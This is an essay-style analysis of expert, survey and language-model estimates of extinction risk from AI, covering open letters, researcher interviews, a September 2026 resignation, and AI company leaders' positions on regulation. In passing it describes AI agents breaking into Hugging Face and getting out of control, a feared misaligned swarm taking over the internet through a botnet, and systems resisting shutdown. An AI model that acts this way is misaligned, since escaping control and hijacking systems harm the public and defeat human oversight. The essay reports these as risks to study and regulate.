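In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the published graph. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, these estimates differed by a factor of at least 100 even after months of debate. At least one of these groups must be badly wrong, so a single expert's figure deserves little trust.

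Experts can be informative about what raises or lowers a risk even if they have little idea how large it is. For example, optimists and pessimists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel agreed on why rapid progress would raise the risk from AI.

Wide disagreement also makes averages hard to interpret. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for the probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but warns that means are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. For example, a forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million has an overall probability of about 0.5 per cent, which matches neither possibility. That is still the right figure to use if she must decide before learning more.

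Ignorance is no reason to favour low estimates either. The essay lists reasons why forecasters might exaggerate, such as that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up the subject, but leaves out reasons why they might underestimate. Its authors defend this omission by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. That is a good question, because their claim is also a prediction about extinction, and the essay gives no reference class or tested model for it.

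### Deciding without a reliable number

A government has to decide whether to regulate AI even if nobody can give it a reliable estimate of the risk. If it lets companies release ever more capable models without binding rules, it is treating the risk as small enough to accept, whether or not any official states a probability. A stated probability at least gives critics something to challenge. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, rejecting the idea that policymakers can separate out "speculative" risks and give them lower priority.

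The two Princeton authors want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This works well for cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, which people can support without believing any of the percentages. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific" but still wants governments to regulate AI, according to Prothom Alo. The approach is harder to apply to expensive measures. A government that refuses to halt the training of larger models, because it considers the danger too speculative, has in effect judged the risk to be below some level.

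Supporters of precaution reply that a precise number is unnecessary because a risk of a few per cent is enough to justify precaution when everyone could die. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe on this scale would have drastic implications, so they want better grounds for the figure. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice.

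The comparison is unfair to someone who has good reason to believe in a 5 per cent risk, which is not tiny, but it reveals a weakness in the calculation. If each life is worth $10 million, as American agencies roughly assume, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. A rule that cost the world $1 trillion would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. It would be a terrible mistake if it raised the chance by the same amount, for instance by moving development to a country with weaker safeguards. Nobody can predict the effect of a law that precisely. The possible loss is large enough to justify studying the risk and spending money to reduce it, but choosing between policies also requires evidence about which would reduce it.

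### Why 241 language models agree on 10 per cent

Language models can repeat published estimates, which may then be mistaken for new evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without access to the web. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent gave estimates between 0 and 70 per cent.

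The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Kauk averaged each model's answers but used a single answer from each researcher, and averaging narrows the spread. This explains little of the difference, because the study's figures on how much each model's answers varied suggest that the models' standard deviation would have been only about 6 points if each model had answered once.

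Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. The influence of published estimates is probably greater than this, because a model can repeat what it learned in training without naming the source. Models have many such estimates to learn from. For example, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a blog post from September 2026, repeats the survey medians of 5 to 10 per cent and adds that later, smaller surveys found similar numbers. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

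Agreement between sources that share an origin is weak evidence. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of all 241 models would be about as accurate as the average of two models with unrelated errors, because 241 / (1 + 240 × 0.5) is roughly 2. The narrow spread doesn't show whether the models share errors, since a shared error moves all the answers in the same direction.

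The latest AI Impacts survey also had a median of 10 per cent. About half the models came out before March 2026, six months before those results, so those models can't have got the figure from the survey. They could easily have picked it up elsewhere, for example from the 2023 question about loss of control. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, recently told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Someone who sees the figures from the survey, the models and Hinton may think they were reached independently.

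The same can happen among human forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that the tournament's published medians could become the starting point for later forecasts. The danger is greatest when organisers reward people for predicting each other's answers. The tournament's organisers did this because nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. Tetlock's new project relies on AI forecasters, so their low estimates may also be influenced by published ones.

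Repetition may not fully explain Kauk's results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7 per cent for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2 per cent for one at the highest. Kauk thinks recent models' answers may rest partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but says the results don't show this. One test he suggests is to exclude published estimates from a model's training data and see whether its answer changes.

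## Open letters, interviews and resignations

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use it, but outsiders can sometimes see what an expert gave up to make it public. An engineer who resigns over a danger loses her salary, so she probably believes what she says. Her resignation doesn't show how many of her colleagues agree, because nobody asked the ones who stayed. Surveys do count opinions, but respondents give up nothing by answering, so their sincerity is harder to judge.

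Silence from AI company employees is poor evidence that they disagree with public warnings about AI risk. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, according to The Hill. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

### Four open letters

Four letters have received the most attention, the first three from non-profits that campaign about the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May, and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July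 2026.

| Letter | Demand | Signatures | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Geoffrey Hinton |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None, except that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority" | More than 350 at launch | Elon Musk, Meta's leaders |
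| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | More than 800 public figures at launch, 71,390 signatures by July 2026 | Musk, Hassabis, Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government supports international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 by early August | Staff of Musk's company xAI |

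The pause letter made a specific demand of a handful of companies. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023), and Hinton, who still worked for Google, was avoiding criticism of any company. The Decoder lists the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Musk, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, among the signatories. People who think AI is dangerously capable and people who think it is unreliable can both want a pause. Signing didn't commit anyone to much, and Musk had his own AI company by July.

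The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from Bengio, Russell and others, and that everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. It acknowledges that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter and that someone maliciously added false names before the launch. The institute vouched only for the names at the top of the list, so 31,810 is a rough count of supporters. Nobody knows how many people read the letter and decided not to sign.

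Two months later, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton signed the extinction statement. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers at launch, and the Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. People could sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 90, and whether they wanted a treaty or more money for research. The statement is therefore good evidence that leading people in the field take extinction seriously, but it doesn't show whether they want binding rules.

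Others organised against both letters. In July 2023 BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, circulated a letter whose signatories rejected the doomsday predictions, according to Fortune (2023). BCS called the proposed pause unrealistic and said it "played into the hands of bad actors".

The superintelligence statement is the only one of the four that calls for a prohibition, and its signatories interpret that word differently. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Bengio explained what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an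 evangelical leader, called building superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Bengio evidently accepts that the prohibition could end one day, while Moore would presumably make it permanent.

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, summed up the statement as "experts want to ban it". Hinton and Bengio are among the experts who do, but the signatories also include Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and 5,000 people who signed through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A count of signatures can't show what share of experts agree. The heads of the leading companies did not sign. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged Musk, Hassabis and Amodei to do so, because all three had said either that they would slow down if they could or that they wished for more time.

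Company leaders signed letters that required little or nothing of their companies, but mostly did not sign letters calling for them to stop. They may have been protecting their business, or they may have thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" agree on

"Pacing the Frontier" is better evidence of opinion inside the companies than the three earlier letters, because only company employees could sign it. According to a copy of the list made on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. They included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories say there is a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our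 ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They don't mention extinction or give a probability.

Andrew Trask made a rough estimate of the share of each company's staff who signed this letter by dividing the number of signatories by staff numbers from LinkedIn. His results, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, were 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because the signatories from Google include people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. That could reflect what they have seen at work, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, and the company probably attracts people who share that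 worry.

More than nine in ten employees did not sign the letter, but they did not necessarily all oppose it. Some may never have seen it, and many worked in sales, recruitment or other jobs far from research. Well-known researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate than staff in general.

Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore hardly an act of defiance, but 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Presumably some of them still saw a risk in giving their names.

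Seventy people added comments, which show that people with different views supported the same request. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Francesca Surraco, also at Anthropic, called for binding oversight now because the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary promises. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposes regulatory capture and is wary of how governments might use the technology. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that the ability to "pace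 the frontier" still needed a much clearer definition.

They could all sign because the request is for preparation, and a person can consistently want the tools for a slowdown while hoping never to use them. But if Congress voted on an actual limit, Carroll and Moore would disagree, and perhaps Surraco and Krisciunas would too.

Journalists sometimes confused preparing for an AI slowdown with calling for one. Fortune (2026) correctly reported that the employees wanted tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". The L.A. Times later described them as urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, which goes well beyond what they signed.

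Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event described above, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. He suspected that the phrase "address emerging risks" was chosen so that readers would think of recent break-ins by AI agents, while many signatories would have in mind machines that escape control and replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but approves, because plainer words would have drawn fewer signatures. Both may be right, since the vague wording that gains signatures also makes each one less informative.

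Because the wording of open letters differs, an expert can object to one and sign another without changing their mind about the danger. In October 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the superintelligence statement, partly because he couldn't see how research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier". He said he didn't know whether it would ever be necessary to slow AI down, but that having no plan for doing so would be negligent.

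### Interviews with 25 researchers

Unlike open letters, interviews let people give their reasons in their own words. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 agreed. Seven worked for frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

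Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the gravest and most pressing dangers that AI poses. They and others feared a feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system designs a better one until the process no longer needs people. In 18 interviews, researchers described this as a risk that makes other risks worse. One said it felt like "a superset worry", because a system that improves itself would get better at everything, including hacking and designing weapons. In 17 interviews, they feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six mentioned that whoever automated AI research first might gain lasting power over everyone else, and six mentioned lost jobs or people becoming irrelevant.

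The figure of 80 per cent (20 out of 25) can't be applied to the whole field. The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They deliberately included critics, but people who have written about a feedback loop in AI research are more likely than their colleagues to think it matters, whether they see it as a hope or a danger.

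The counts are approximate. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the study's charts, and Field identified the broader themes without a second person to check them. According to the summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. But in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, and several others thought it would depend on the company or on government action. Both figures support the broad finding that many participants expect secrecy.

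Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research, through steady improvement in coding and then in running experiments. Academics more often expected major obstacles, above all in choosing which ideas are worth testing. A doctoral student argued that nobody can predict which idea will change the field, so it is very hard to train a machine to recognise one. Sixteen of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so scepticism was not confined to universities. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves in this way.

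Participants had several explanations for the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched years of progress prove one objection after another false. But strong believers are also more likely to join such companies, and companies have investors to impress. Academics described pressure in the other direction. One said that a colleague who raised such scenarios risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is common, some academics may be more worried than they say, and some company staff less worried. Such social pressure could also affect who answers a survey and how they answer, though anonymity should reduce it.

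Field and colleagues asked participants about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Participants agreed on the danger but were divided on these limits. Some pointed out that a precise limit, such as a test score, soon stops measuring what people fear, while a vague one is impossible to enforce. A company researcher called verification "a nightmare". The former company researcher who had seen one objection after another turn out to be false worried that limits set too early would block useful work and limits set too late would be useless. Almost all participants favoured more transparency, for example a duty to report how far a company has automated its own research. Such a duty would also be binding regulation, but much milder than a ban.

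### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his most widely shared claim, that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said this was not marketing, and that senior people expressed the same fear in private but used milder words with the press.

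Coxon's resignation is strong evidence of his own views. His claim about "the people building AI" is weaker evidence of theirs, because it is one man's report of private conversations, probably with people who trusted him because they shared his worries. He also doesn't say how likely they think extinction is. A colleague who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1 per cent and one who thinks it more likely than not would both believe that AI could kill everyone by then.

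Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger meant by about 2036, whereas Coxon meant by 2030. The L.A. Times article gives Hubinger's period correctly, but the summary above it gives "this decade", which shortens the period by more than half.

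Other researchers replied over the next day to Coxon, who had given up his job. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had previously worked at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among her peers and that there was no viable scientific plan yet for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up his shares in the company for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo's staff asked whether he and his colleagues would still give up their shares when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

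Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious about extinction and didn't know what probability to give it. But he thought AI could go badly in a number of ways, and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all at the current pace.

Two researchers with long records in the field also gave warnings on 9 and 10 September. In the BBC interview mentioned above, Hinton called an estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction reasonable. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano gave no figure, and irreversible loss of control is a broader danger than extinction.

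David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study and head of Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, made the strongest policy demand. He told the L.A. Times, "We need to stop AI now," which Hubinger had not called for in his post.

Zeteo collected statements from nine people, including Coxon, whose post got 24 million views. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have about 26,000 employees, by Trask's count, and neither the statements nor the view count shows what the other employees think. The AI Impacts surveys are a better guide to how unusual Hubinger's opinion is. About half the researchers who answered the latest extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, but most of them were not given a time limit. Hubinger gave more than 10 per cent within ten years, so he is far more worried than a typical respondent.

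Many outside experts would consider his estimate much too high. About three months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming rapid progress. The panel answered before the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds, but that alone can't explain so large a gap.

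The L.A. Times summarised two main replies from optimists to the warnings. The first was that earlier predictions of doom, such as those about nuclear power, overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, mostly failed because people noticed the problems and fixed them. But governments and companies fixed Y2K by spending heavily before the deadline, so that example supports taking precautions. The second, more serious reply was that even a very capable AI system would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would give them a chance to stop it. This fits the RAND finding that anyone trying to cause human extinction would face major constraints. Whether people could stop the system would depend on whether they recognised what it was doing in time and how much of the physical world they had already let it run.

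## What the heads of AI companies say about catastrophe and regulation

The heads of AI companies decide how fast their companies build AI. Several have warned of catastrophe, some for more than a decade, while building the systems they warn about. The table shows their best-known probability estimates, which refer to different outcomes.

| Person | Occasion | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
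| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Podcast, October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation |
| Dario Amodei | Conference, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really bad" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Conference, March 2024 | 10 or 20% | AI ends humanity |
| Elon Musk | Interview, September 2026 | About 10% | AI turns out badly |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Podcast, July 2025 | "Non-zero" | AI causes a catastrophe |

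Amodei's 2023 figure covered models that go wrong by themselves, misuse by people or states, and conflict over AI, so it was not an estimate of extinction. Hassabis declined to give a number because it would suggest a precision that nobody has. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia generally discuss or dismiss the danger without giving a number.

Musk's estimate of the risk from AI probably didn't fall in September 2026, although the reported figures differ. Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). About two weeks later Musk told China Media Group that he saw a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome and 10 per cent of a bad one, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). Bad outcomes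 include more than the destruction of humanity, so they should have the higher probability. Musk evidently uses both figures loosely for a risk he considers serious but unlikely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. He now objects to treating the danger as a fixed number, or AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". His earlier estimate of 25 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the risk of *unregulated* AI, since he didn't say which rules he was assuming. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make AI safe.

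### Amodei's growing demands

Amodei called for stronger regulation over the course of 2026. In January he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He still considered transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety practices, "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June he thought such laws were no longer enough, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argued that governments should have the power to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system.

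In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of systems might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

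Few warnings by executives are as specific as Amodei's, which gives a mechanism, a scale and a period that ends in September 2027. It is still hard to prove wrong, because he predicted what a swarm could be capable of, not that one would do it. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity* (2026) reports that some experts consider a takeover of the internet far-fetched because it is so fragmented. Damage on the scale Amodei described would exceed the Delphi study's monetary threshold for catastrophe but fall far short of extinction.

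On 30 November Amodei proposed what a law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) lists the main elements:

- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with "employee-like access".
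- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies meet set safety standards before they make their models more capable.

The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and give people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei considers it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks today's models can't do this but models in the near future may.

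Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Some safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to the plan's controls. He asked who would control the officials with power to switch AI off, and predicted that large companies would write the rules to keep smaller ones out.

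### Altman's limits on superintelligence

Altman's position on government approval has changed more than once. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

Altman published his latest proposal on 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a system with exactly the goals its makers intended if nobody could understand what it was doing. They would raise the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want companies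 to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman called this "not a natural position for me" because he loves technological acceleration.

The proposal resembles Altman's 2023 licensing idea without the licensing agency. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To measure models against the limits, OpenAI favours a combination of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could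 therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at solving problems. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't check them because they come from internal software.

### Hassabis and Musk

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on FINRA, a private body that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers under a government regulator's supervision. FINRA has power over its members because a broker it expels can't trade with the public. An AI standards body would need similar power, which only a law could give it.

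In October he told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents were "early warning shots" and that bigger ones could come within a year or two if security didn't improve, according to The News' *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He added that current systems are too weak to cause major damage. His forecast is milder than Amodei's but covers much the same period.

Musk has warned about AI for longer than any of the others and has founded two companies to build it. In July 2026 an interviewer from The Economist asked whether he still saw a 10 to 20 per cent risk of killer robots destroying civilisation. Musk didn't deny the danger but advised people to enjoy the journey, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026). In September he said the risks would grow unless companies took more precautions, and proposed that leading companies test each other's models before release,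 according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. He thought China might join. Rivals have the skill and incentive to find faults in each other's models, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults or steal ideas, so someone neutral would have to settle disputes.

### Zuckerberg, Huang and LeCun

In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who talk up AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". When he announced in July 2025 that Meta would pursue superintelligence, he said it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. After signing the White House accord in September 2026, he called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).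 The accord's controls are voluntary, and he didn't ask for a law.

Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, has been openly hostile to the warnings. At a Paris conference in June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and accused him of thinking it so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thinks safety comes from developing technology in the open, where others can examine it. This is a fair point about testing, but it doesn't address misuse, because a company can't take back a model it has published, even if the model can help design a virus. Nvidia nevertheless signed the 2026 accord.

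Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He was then Meta's chief AI scientist and has since left to found his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, so making them larger will never bring human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build goals and limits into a machine from the start.

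If LeCun is right about language models, dangerous systems are further away than Amodei thinks. But LeCun's own company is trying to build machines that understand the world, so the disagreement is more about timing than safety. His point about domination also doesn't address instrumental convergence, since a system could resist being switched off without any wish for power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models with all the weaknesses LeCun describes, and they still got out of control, so a system can do harm without human-level intelligence.

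### The case for staying at the front

Executives who fear AI usually justify building it by saying that others will build it anyway, so it's better to have careful people in the lead. Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he similarly wrote that its leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

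Beyond the argument for getting there first, Amodei thinks a successful careful company makes its rivals more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. A leading company can also publish safety techniques for others to copy, and lawmakers are more likely to listen to it.

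Amodei acknowledges a drawback, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". As a hypothetical example, suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 per cent if Anthropic had never existed. If its example led rivals to adopt safeguards that cut the risk by a quarter, the risk would fall to 15 per cent. But if competition from Anthropic also raised the risk by a third, by leaving everyone less time for safety work, it would return to 20 per cent. Amodei's case depends on the first effect outweighing the second, and nobody has measured either.

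The strongest objection to the argument that "others will build it anyway" is that every company can use it, and by acting on it they make its premise true. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 because they didn't trust Google. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they didn't trust OpenAI with safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023 because he didn't trust any of them. Each new company gave the others another rival to cite, and by 2026 the people who had predicted in 2015 that others would build advanced AI were building it themselves.

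A defender can reply that Anthropic has already entered the race, and that if it closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would carry on. That is true, and it makes the objection weaker against continuing than against entering. But the fact that rivals would carry on is also a reason for binding rules. A company that would slow down if its rivals did would lose nothing from a law that slows all of them, so its support for such a law is a good test of whether it means what it says.

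The argument also doesn't show that a careful company must lead. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company in second place. thezvi responds that a company slightly behind could set a good example without pushing the frontier forward. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. A treaty could make such a pause feasible, but if Amodei would still think it undesirable, competition isn't his real reason for continuing development.

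### Pledges and pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks. According to Prothom Alo, it argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. This reasoning is consistent with what Amodei has always said. But the pledge was only worth something if Anthropic kept it when rivals were close behind, and Anthropic decided it couldn't do that.

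In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a weaker commitment than the old pledge, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe rather than on safeguards that someone can check. thezvi doesn't see why Amodei expects to notice in time if he is wrong.

Even so, Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the pledge. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had caused it and that it would last longer if the work wasn't finished. For 14 days, Anthropic also keeps new frontier models from helping to develop future ones, except in safety research. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period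 four to six times as long. One would expect this difference from a company that is willing to go slower if its rivals have to as well, but it also shows how little Anthropic will do alone.

The restraint took longer to affect product releases. Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has since paused further general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same report, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's call to slow down.

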